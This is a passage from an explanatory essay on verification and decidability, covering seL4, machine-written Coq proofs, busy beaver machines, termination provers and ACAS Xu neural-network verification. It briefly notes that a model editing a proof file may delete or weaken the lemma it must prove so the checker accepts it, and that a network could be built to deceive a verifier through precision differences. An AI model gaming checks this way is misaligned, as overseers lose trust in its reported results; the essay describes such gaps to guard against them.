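Critics can object that this success depends on being free to change the program to suit the proof, and that developers of neural networks lack this freedom. An optimisation procedure adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well on training data, without regard to whether a proof will succeed. There is no intermediate description, like the Haskell prototype, to divide the proof into manageable steps, and developers can't rewrite a line of code when the proof gets stuck. For a chatbot, they also have no abstract specification to start from. Size adds to the difficulty. Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would need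 about a hundred times the work.

This is a strong objection to expecting a proof like seL4's for a large trained network, but it is not an undecidability result. Developers do choose a network's architecture and training method, and can train networks that are easier to verify. Researchers have also proved some properties of small trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

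Another response is to verify what the network produces instead of the network itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In one version of this approach, an AI system writes a program or plan together with a proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects the pair.

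As with proposed invariants, the checker's soundness does not depend on the AI system's reliability. If the checker rejects a harmless program because the proof is missing or wrong, the AI system can try to repair the proof or, like the seL4 team, write a different program that is easier to verify.

### Machine-written proofs

This is practical only if machines can write long proofs about software, and until recently they were poor at it. Rango, a 2025 system cited in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), proved 32.0% of 10,396 theorems from projects in the theorem prover Coq.

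seL4 itself has served as a test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small language model on seL4 proofs, leaving out those they would test it on. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, but on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from seL4 on which language models' proofs kept failing, even after several rounds of repair with the prover's error messages.

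Kan and colleagues got much better results with Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model. They tested it on the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. They removed the human-written proof of each lemma (an auxiliary theorem) and had the model write a new one. Coq checked each attempt. If one failed, the model received the failing step, the error message and what remained to be proved, and could try again up to 30 times.

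The model proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2% of them at the first attempt. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours, and the whole run took about 380 hours of model time. The model also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about the Rust programming language's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library on which Rango had proved barely one in eight.

Iris is a public library, so the original proofs may have been in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, the model's proofs differed from the originals. They also gave it 72 lemmas that had not been proved before in Lean, another theorem prover, and it proved them all. But similar results already had Coq proofs, so this is weaker evidence that the model could handle entirely new material.

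More importantly, people had already written the definitions and stated all the lemmas. Experts writing a library divide its subject into steps small enough to prove, and much of the work on seL4 went into finding such steps. The experiment shows that a machine can fill in thousands of missing proofs, but it does not show that a machine can find the 150 or so invariants of a new kernel.

Besides using Coq, Kan and colleagues checked that each lemma was still in the file in its original form. A model that can edit the file freely may delete the lemma it is supposed to prove, or replace it with a weaker one, and Coq will accept the file because everything left in it is correct.

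None of this affects what is decidable. The model and Coq together work like `find`, except that the model's guesses are far better and the search stops after a fixed number of attempts. Stopping without a proof does not show that a statement is false or has no proof. The model does change how much work a proof takes. If a proof that once took person-years takes days of computing, many more programs may become worth verifying.

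### Specifying the physical world

Making proofs easier to produce does not help if nobody can write the right specification. seL4's specification describes memory, threads and messages, which are already precisely defined. Specifying that a robot never injures anyone, or that a new drug is safe, requires a world model that covers bodies, materials and human behaviour. A plan may be provably safe in the model and still do harm in a way the model omits. seL4's confidentiality proof has a similar gap, because its model does not include the timing of operations.

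Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possible events without predicting everything, and a proof then covers all of them. seL4's proof does this for user programs, about which it assumes almost nothing. But that works because the hardware confines these programs to their own memory. If a model of a city allowed people and vehicles to do anything, very little could be proved about a delivery robot there. A narrower model might exclude the event that causes an accident.

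The seL4 Foundation accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to test them by other means. For a kernel, these assumptions can be short and specific enough for engineers to examine one at a time. The approach therefore looks most promising for software, and for machines in controlled surroundings, where engineers can measure what the model assumes. For an AI system that acts freely among people, a proof could move most of the uncertainty into the world model without removing much of it.

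## The busy beaver machines and how often halting can be decided

Every halting checker fails on infinitely many programs, but a typical program could still be easy to check. The seL4 kernel is weak evidence about typical programs, because its developers designed it to be verifiable. Mathematicians have studied the question by trying to decide halting for every program up to a certain size, and by calculating how the share of easy cases changes as programs grow.

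### The busy beaver function

The simplest programs for this purpose are Turing machines with few states. Such a machine moves along a tape of cells, each of which contains 0 or 1. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Here are the rules of a machine with two states:

```python
rules = {                          # (state, symbol read): (symbol to write, move, next state)
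    ("A", 0): (1, "right", "B"),
    ("A", 1): (1, "left", "B"),
    ("B", 0): (1, "left", "A"),
}                                  # no rule for ("B", 1), so the machine halts there
```

It starts in state A on a blank tape, which has 0 in every cell and no end in either direction:

| Step | State | Reads | Writes | Moves | 1s on the tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | right | 1 |
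| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | left | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | left | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | left | 3 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 | right | 4 |
| 6 | B | 1 | halts | | 4 |

In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long such a machine can run if it eventually halts. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, starting from a blank tape. No two-state machine that halts takes more steps than the one above, so S(2) = 6.

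If an n-state machine started on a blank tape has not halted after S(n) steps, it never will. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore let us decide whether any given machine halts on a blank tape. No such algorithm exists, because that question is undecidable. But each S(n) is a single number, and people may still be able to prove its value for a particular n.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) recounts the slow progress on finding busy beaver values. Radó and Shen Lin proved that S(3) = 21. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum.

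### All the five-state machines

The table of a five-state machine has ten entries. Each entry either specifies one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of five states, or is missing, which makes 2 × 2 × 5 + 1 = 21 options. So there are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, tables. Most of them differ only in rules that the machine never uses or in the names of the states. To avoid such duplicates, one can start with an empty table, run the machine until it reaches a missing rule, and only then try each way of filling it in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

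In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up bbchallenge, an online collaboration to settle them all. Hundreds of people took part, most of them without an academic post and some of them anonymous. They wrote programs that always stop and report that a machine halts, that it never halts, or that the answer is unknown. Machines that one program left unknown went on to the next. In the final proof, the numbers are roughly as follows:

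| Method | Machines that never halt | Machines that halt |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Finding a closed set of configurations | 6,011,759 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Converting it into a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

A loop here is a pattern that repeats forever, either in the same place or shifted along the tape each time. Many other machines never loop, and for these the collaboration used closed sets. A configuration consists of the machine's state, its position and the contents of the tape. A set of configurations is closed if every step from a configuration in the set leads to a configuration in the set. If a closed set contains the starting configuration and the machine halts in none of its configurations, the machine runs forever.

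For example, a machine might have a single rule: in state A, on reading 0, write 1, move right and stay in A. The set can then contain every configuration in which the machine is in state A and reads a 0, with only 0s to the right. The starting configuration, with a blank tape, is in the set. Each step leads to another configuration in the set, and none of them halts, because the machine halts only on reading a 1. A static analyser makes the same three checks on a loop invariant. As in abstract interpretation, the set may include configurations that the machine never reaches.

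Finding a suitable set was sometimes much harder than checking it. For 40 machines, the final proof contains the data that define the set, which people had found with other programs or by hand.

Thirteen machines resisted every general method. One of them, Skelet #1, does end up in a loop, but only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and each repetition then takes 8,468,569,863 steps. Another keeps two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and would halt if the counters ever got out of step. The last to fall was Skelet #17, whose proof runs to almost 7,000 lines. (The names come from Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, who had published a list of 43 unsolved machines in 2003.)

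In spring 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, the theorem prover that also checked the machine-written Iris proofs. The proof generates all the machines within Coq, so Coq also verifies that none is missing. Checking it takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to read only one 121-line file, which states the theorem and defines its terms. Volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean in July 2026, with help from the language model Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

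We now know that S(5) = 47,176,870, so anyone can decide whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps, which a laptop can do easily. The result does not cover other starting tapes. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether some five-state machine can simulate every Turing machine from a suitable starting tape.

Loop detection settled 96.7% of the machines, and only about one in 14 million needed its own proof. But five states are very few, and most of these machines do nothing interesting, so these figures don't show that typical programs are easy to decide.

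### Six states

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. Some of them halt, but only after too many steps to simulate one by one. The current champion runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Here 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

Machines that seem to run forever are a more serious obstacle. The best-known example is Antihydra, which mxdys reported in June 2024. This short program, adapted from BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, halts if and only if the six-state machine does:

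```python
h = 8
c = 0
while c != -1:
    if h % 2 == 0:
        c = c + 2
    else:
        c = c - 1
    h = h + h // 2        # h // 2 is half of h, rounded down
```

The values of `h` begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90. The program halts if at any point the odd values so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Nobody has proved that this never happens. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is also open. That conjecture says that if one starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd, one always reaches 1.

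Almost everyone who has studied Antihydra expects it to run forever. Suppose each value of `h` were odd or even with equal probability. Then `c` would rise by 2 or fall by 1 each round, an average gain of 1/2. Let r be the probability that `c` ever drops to one below its current value. Half of the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then drop by 3, which has probability r³. So r = 1/2 + r³/2, and the solution that fits a rising average is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

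People have run the program for 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, and by then `c` was above 2^37. For the program to halt, `c` would have to lose all of that. The probability is less than 0.618 to the power 2^37, a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros after the point.

This calculation is not a proof, because the values of `h` follow a fixed rule and are not random. Blanchard and colleagues mention that a bad model of this kind can predict with certainty that a machine halts when it provably never does. They still find the reasoning convincing enough to call such claims "probvious", a blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious".

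Anyone who determines S(6) has to settle whether Antihydra and at least a dozen similar machines halt. The list of unsolved six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, shrank from 1,064 in late July 2026 to 608 at the end of October, and BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's progress to AI systems that search for proofs. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They present the prediction as part of a hopeful tradition, since earlier ones like it turned out to be wrong.

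### A machine that set theory cannot settle

With more states, a machine can search for a counterexample to a well-known conjecture. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. For certain larger machines, the accepted axioms of mathematics provably cannot settle whether the machine halts.

Mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics from the axioms of set theory known as ZFC. A machine can work through all possible proofs from these axioms, like the program `find` in the previous section, and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. This machine runs forever exactly when the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that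 this machine runs forever.

Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this type, with 7,910 states, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). It relies on a theorem that has no published proof. Others have since built much smaller machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one with 748 states from 2016 and one with 432 from August 2025. The smallest it lists has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov announced that machine on 21 October 2026, together with a formal verification that he produced with Claude's help.

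ZFC cannot prove the value of S(215) either. If ZFC could, running this machine for that many steps would yield a proof in ZFC that the machine never halts. The proof that S(5) = 47,176,870 can be carried out in ZFC, so the smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of S(n) is between 6 and 215. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

The first section showed that any sound proof system with checkable proofs must lack a proof that some program never halts, even though the program never does. This machine is an explicit example for ZFC. Most mathematicians still believe that it runs forever, because they believe that ZFC is consistent. If we add "ZFC is consistent" to the axioms, the proof that it runs forever takes a few lines. There is then another machine that runs forever, but the stronger system cannot prove that it does.

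### Random machines on a one-way tape

Machines like these can be both hard to decide and very rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, asked how rare such machines are. They considered machines whose tape has a left end. A machine that tries to move left from the first cell falls off the tape and stops without reaching the halt state, so they do not count this as halting.

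Each table for n states has 2n entries, and each entry has 4(n + 1) options: two symbols, two directions and n + 1 next states, including the halt state. Let all these tables be equally likely. A set of machines has asymptotic probability one if its share of all n-state machines approaches 100% as n grows. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that there is such a set on which a fast algorithm decides halting. It amounts to this:

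```python
def quick_check(machine):
    seen = set()
    while machine.state not in seen:
        seen.add(machine.state)
        machine.step()
        if machine.halted:
            return "halts"
        if machine.off_the_tape:
            return "never halts"
    return "don't know"
```

The loop runs at most n times, because after that some state must have repeated. We still need to prove that `quick_check` almost never returns "don't know".

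If the number of states n is much larger than a given number of steps k, a random machine will very probably enter a new state at each of its first k steps. The rules for a new state have not affected anything so far, so the machine is equally likely to move left or right, and its position behaves like a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind returns to its starting point with probability one, and a walk that starts at the left end of a tape likewise eventually falls off with probability one. Choosing k large enough, and then n large enough for that k, therefore brings the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state as close to 100% as one likes.

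Half of all machines fall off the tape at the first step. A random walk has about an 8% chance of still being on the tape after 100 steps and about a 1% chance after 6,400. Raising the share that falls off from 92% to 99% therefore requires machines with a very large number of states.

The theorem is true because almost every random machine falls off the end of its tape. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that other undecidable questions become easy for the same reason, such as whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs. When the input is a row of 1s, a typical machine falls off after reading a few of them, so it does the same on every longer row.

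### How the result depends on the model

The proof no longer works on a tape without ends, because a machine cannot fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether their theorem holds for such machines. They could show only that halting is decidable for about 13.5% of them, the machines with no rule that leads to the halt state. The probability that a given rule avoids the halt state is n/(n + 1), so the probability that all 2n rules do is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e² as n grows.

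Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that, for every version of the Turing machine, no algorithm can decide halting on a decidable set of machines if the share of n-state machines outside the set shrinks exponentially as n grows. Any machine M with m states can be enlarged to n states by adding n − m states with arbitrary rules. The enlarged machine never enters the added states, so it behaves exactly as M does. A random n-state machine is an enlarged copy of M with probability 1/(4(n + 1))^(2m). For a fixed M, this probability falls much more slowly than exponentially as n grows, so for some n the enlarged copies cannot all lie outside the set. If the algorithm existed, one could search for a copy inside the set and run the algorithm on that copy to find out whether M halts. This would work for every M, so it would solve the halting problem.

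About one in 2 × 10^31 machines with 100 states contains Antihydra in its first six states. This share shrinks only slowly as the machines get larger.

In some programming languages, even the weaker result of Hamkins and Miasnikov is false. Suppose that programs are strings of bits and that any program may end with a comment, which has no effect. For any halting checker, there is a program that applies the checker to its own text, comment included, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If this program is 10,000 bits long without the comment, then at every greater length, a share of at least 2^(−10,000) of all strings consists of this program followed by a comment, and the checker fails on every one of them. This lower bound is tiny, but it doesn't depend on the length of the strings, so the share on which the checker fails doesn't approach zero as they get longer.

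*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) studies languages with a similar property, in which translating a program from any other language adds at most a fixed number of bits. It shows that in these languages the share of programs that halt does not approach a limit as program length grows, so there is no single answer to what percentage of programs halt.

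It is also easy to design a language in which nearly everything is decidable:

```python
def run_padded(text):
    half = len(text) // 2
    if text[:half] != " " * half:       # is the first half all spaces?
        return 0
    return run(text[half:])
```

One can still write every program in this language by putting enough spaces in front of it. But almost all texts begin with too few spaces, so they return 0. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) would call the halting problem here "almost decidable", meaning it is decidable on some decidable set whose share of all cases approaches 100%.

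Real programming languages are a little like this. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that most texts are not valid C++ programs because they contain syntax errors. If we count such texts as programs that do nothing, almost every program is trivial, and the valid programs, including every one anyone has run, are a negligible fraction of the total.

### Termination provers on real code

To find out how often halting can be decided for the programs people write, one has to try it on those programs. Termination provers do this by looking for a quantity that cannot go on decreasing forever. Take this loop, in which `x` and `y` are whole numbers and `read_input` always returns a whole number of at least 0:

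```python
while x > 0:
    if y > 0:
        y = y - 1
    else:
        x = x - 1
        y = read_input()
```

This loop always halts, although nobody can predict how many rounds it will take, because the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Between any two visits to the top of the loop, either `x` has decreased or `x` is the same and `y` has decreased. Neither number can fall below 0. If the loop ran forever, `x` could therefore decrease only finitely often, and after its last decrease `y` would have to keep decreasing forever, which is impossible.

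In 2006, Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a prover that uses arguments of this form. It collects several quantities and checks that at least one of them has decreased between any two visits. The researchers applied it to Windows device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware such as printers. A driver routine that never returns can hang the whole computer. Terminator could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, with nested loops and pointers.

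Since then, termination has become a regular category of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. Beyer and Strejček (2025), in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, report that the 2025 competition evaluated 62 verification tools on 33,353 tasks with C programs, covering six kinds of property, including termination. Tools can answer "unknown" without losing points, but they lose points for wrong answers. In 2026, SV-COMP ranked PROTON first for termination of C programs, ahead of UAutomizer and AProVE. These rankings compare tools on a chosen set of tasks and don't measure what share of all C programs the tools could handle.

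One reason these tools work is that programmers usually write a loop with some idea of why it will end. The prover has to find that idea, which is often as simple as a counter that goes down. Antihydra, by contrast, turned up in a search through billions of machines, and nobody designed it to do anything. It fits in a few lines of Python, but no prover can yet settle whether it halts.

### "Almost all programs" and AI systems

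The fact that halting is decidable for almost all programs does not show that verifying an AI system is usually feasible in practice. The programs in the theorem are machines with random tables, and halting is easy to decide for them because they fall off the tape. Developers train a network because weights chosen at random would almost never give useful outputs. Trained networks are therefore an extremely small part of all possible networks, and a statement about almost all networks may be false for every one that anybody uses.

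The busy beaver machines show that a program's small size doesn't guarantee an easy proof. Antihydra has only six states, yet mathematicians have not been able to settle whether it halts. This doesn't mean that verifying a network with billions of weights is hopeless. Larger programs are often harder to verify, but people have proved important properties of Airbus's flight-control software and the seL4 kernel, which are far larger than Antihydra.

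The pessimist also generalizes from halting to other properties. Even if a network obviously always halts, it may be difficult to determine whether it ever gives a certain output. That difficulty has different causes than in Antihydra's case, and one has to study it in networks.

The relevant share is the share among networks that a particular training procedure produces. In principle, developers can estimate it by sampling. Suppose they train 1,000 small networks from different random starting weights, and a verifier decides for every one whether it has the property. By the calculation in the section on testing, they can say with 95% confidence that the verifier would fail on fewer than 0.3% of the networks this procedure produces. The figure holds only for that procedure. Developers cannot afford to train a thousand copies of the largest language models, so they would have to test the verifier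 on smaller models and argue separately that the results still hold for larger ones.

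## The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, a decidable case

Undecidability is not an obstacle to verifying feedforward networks that calculate with numbers of fixed precision, which are a large group of trained networks. A feedforward network passes its input once through a fixed sequence of layers. The standard examples are the networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

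### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses sensor data about its own aircraft and a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to give one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

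Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It calculates a score for each piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The network has six layers between the inputs and the scores, with 300 units in total. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

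One can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for all the situations between the entries. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had passed every test, the calculation in the section on testing would show only, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than two encounters in a million.

### Trying every input

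If the computer stores each of the five inputs as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. The following program therefore decides whether a network meets a specification:

```python
def meets(network, spec):
    for x in all_inputs():               # at most 2**160 of them
        if not spec(x, network(x)):
            return False
    return True
```

`spec` checks one input together with the network's output. For example, it might return False if the intruder is close and straight ahead and the advice is "clear of conflict". The program always stops, because there are finitely many inputs, each run of the network takes a fixed number of operations, and `spec` always stops. Its answer is correct because it has checked every case.

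This does not contradict Rice's theorem. The property is extensional and may well be non-trivial, but fixed-precision feedforward networks are not a Turing-complete language, and their inputs are bounded. This bound is essential because questions about programs that always halt can still be undecidable when there are infinitely many inputs.

This result is much stronger than the trivial decidability of questions about a single program, because one known program gives the right answer for every network of this kind and every specification that a computer can check.

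Nobody can finish this exhaustive check, however. At 10^18 evaluations a second, 2^160 evaluations take about 5 × 10^22 years, more than three trillion times the age of the universe. Some properties compare two inputs, for example that a small change in the sensor data never changes the scores by much, and checking these involves up to 2^320 pairs.

The same program would work for a language model with a limited prompt length, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that could check all the inputs of an ACAS Xu network in one second would need about 10^4,952 seconds to check all these prompts.

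### Splitting a network into linear cases

Verifiers avoid enumeration by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units:

> y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 0.5. The interval arithmetic used in static analysers puts both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x between −0.5 and 0.5. Each ReLU unit then returns a value between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1. This bound is sound but too weak, because it allows both units to return 0.5 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and 0.

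A ReLU unit is active if its weighted sum is positive, in which case it passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Once we fix which units are active, the output is a linear function of the input:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x > 0.5 | x − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | x < 0.5 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
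| active | active | none | – | – |

The two linear cases in the first two rows cover everything except a single point, and together the rows prove that y ≤ 0.5.

In a larger network, each case is a linear programming problem, which can be solved exactly. With 300 units there are at most 2^300 cases, so linear properties of ReLU networks are decidable even if the inputs can be any real numbers. But 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of 32-bit inputs. The method is practical only because many units are always active or always inactive over the range of inputs being checked, so the verifier does not have to check both possibilities for them.

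This will not always help. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, like the satisfiability problem in the section on viruses. The proof converts a logical formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", for instance, becomes

> s = (1 − ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁)) + (1 − x₀)

The first bracket is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and the second is 1 if x₀ is 0. So s equals 2 exactly when the formula is true. We still have to exclude inputs such as 0.3, which are neither true nor false. The component in the paper's proof doesn't exclude them, but the small network above does, because y reaches 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast method for satisfiability, and nobody knows of one.

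### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, starts with trial values for all the units, which may be inconsistent, and corrects them one at a time. It puts off splitting on a unit until it has corrected that unit five times. The researchers found that splitting on about 10% of the units often gave bounds tight enough to determine whether each of the others was active.

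They first compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. The best of the five answered three questions. Reluplex answered all eight, none of which took longer than 93 seconds. They then tested ten more demanding properties:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Timed out | Hours for the settled cases |
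|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
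| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Three further properties | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

In all, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 cases in about ten days of computing.

The 35 refutations in the second row arose because the specification was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and this turned out to be acceptable. The remaining refutation was a real discrepancy, an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the plan was to correct it by retraining.

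The researchers also examined how stable the advice is. Around one test point, Reluplex proved in ten minutes that no change of up to 0.025 in each input alters the advice. For changes of up to 0.05, it found a counterexample in 24 seconds.

### Larger networks

Tools have improved greatly since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest that now includes 186 ACAS Xu cases, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three of the 13 tools settled all of them, proving 139 and refuting 47. In 2017, Reluplex averaged an hour and a half per settled case. Two researchers built one of the three tools, Vibecheck, by having Claude write the code over two months.

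Results for other networks in the contest vary:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generating images of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Two vision transformers that classify small photographs have at most 76,000 parameters each. Their designers simplified them because vision transformers are hard to verify.

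The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the image generators are 5,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but they have only five inputs, and each case restricts those inputs to small ranges. In a typical case for classifiers, the verifier checks whether tiny changes to one image can change the answer. A proof covers every image within that small range, but no others.

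Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One such network in the contest classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that the network's answer is correct and stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of the full range. Even with such training, the tool ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 cases from this network and five similar ones, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case.

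Verifiers can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, although a single faulty tool gave most of these answers. To expose errors, the contest includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples and others that encode logical formulas whose satisfiability is known. The organisers eventually want to require every claimed proof in a form that a separate program can check, as Isabelle and Coq already allow.

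### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs concern an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so it may round the result of every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers that are sound only for the idealised network have the wrong target. With 64-bit numbers, even the order of additions can matter:

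```python
big = 2.0 ** 53
print(big + 1 - big)      # prints 0.0
print(big - big + 1)      # prints 1.0
```

A network's behavior can also depend on numerical precision. In floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. If the computer that verifies a network and the one that controls the aircraft use different precision, a network containing such a calculation could behave well on the first and badly on the second. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this, but someone who wanted to deceive a verifier could build it in.

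The verifier's calculations are a second source of error. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected its calculations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

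Rounding also makes verification contests harder to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on that input using one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample doesn't count against a tool that reports a proof. This makes borderline results reproducible, although another computer may still give a different output.

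The usual remedy is a safety margin. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.001, proving y ≤ 0.499 in real-number arithmetic guarantees y ≤ 0.5 in the deployed network. ACAS Xu chooses the advice with the lowest score, so a proof has to show that the right advice scores lower than every alternative by more than twice the possible error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for proofs that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change with its input. The developers of PyRAT, one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu case, say that its results account for rounding when the tool runs on a CPU.

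Rounding doesn't affect decidability, because `meets` runs the deployed network itself, rounding included. If the hardware may perform additions in different orders, the program can try every order, since there are finitely many. But exact verification may become harder in practice. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) points out that verifying networks with low-precision integers is PSPACE-hard for specifications about individual bits. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

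### Smooth networks and the exponential function

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The most familiar is the sigmoid, σ(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Such a network cannot be split into linear cases, and nobody knows whether verification is decidable if its inputs can be any real numbers.

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical terms such as "for all". He then asked whether an algorithm can still do this if the statements may also contain the exponential function. The question has been open since the 1950s, but in 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

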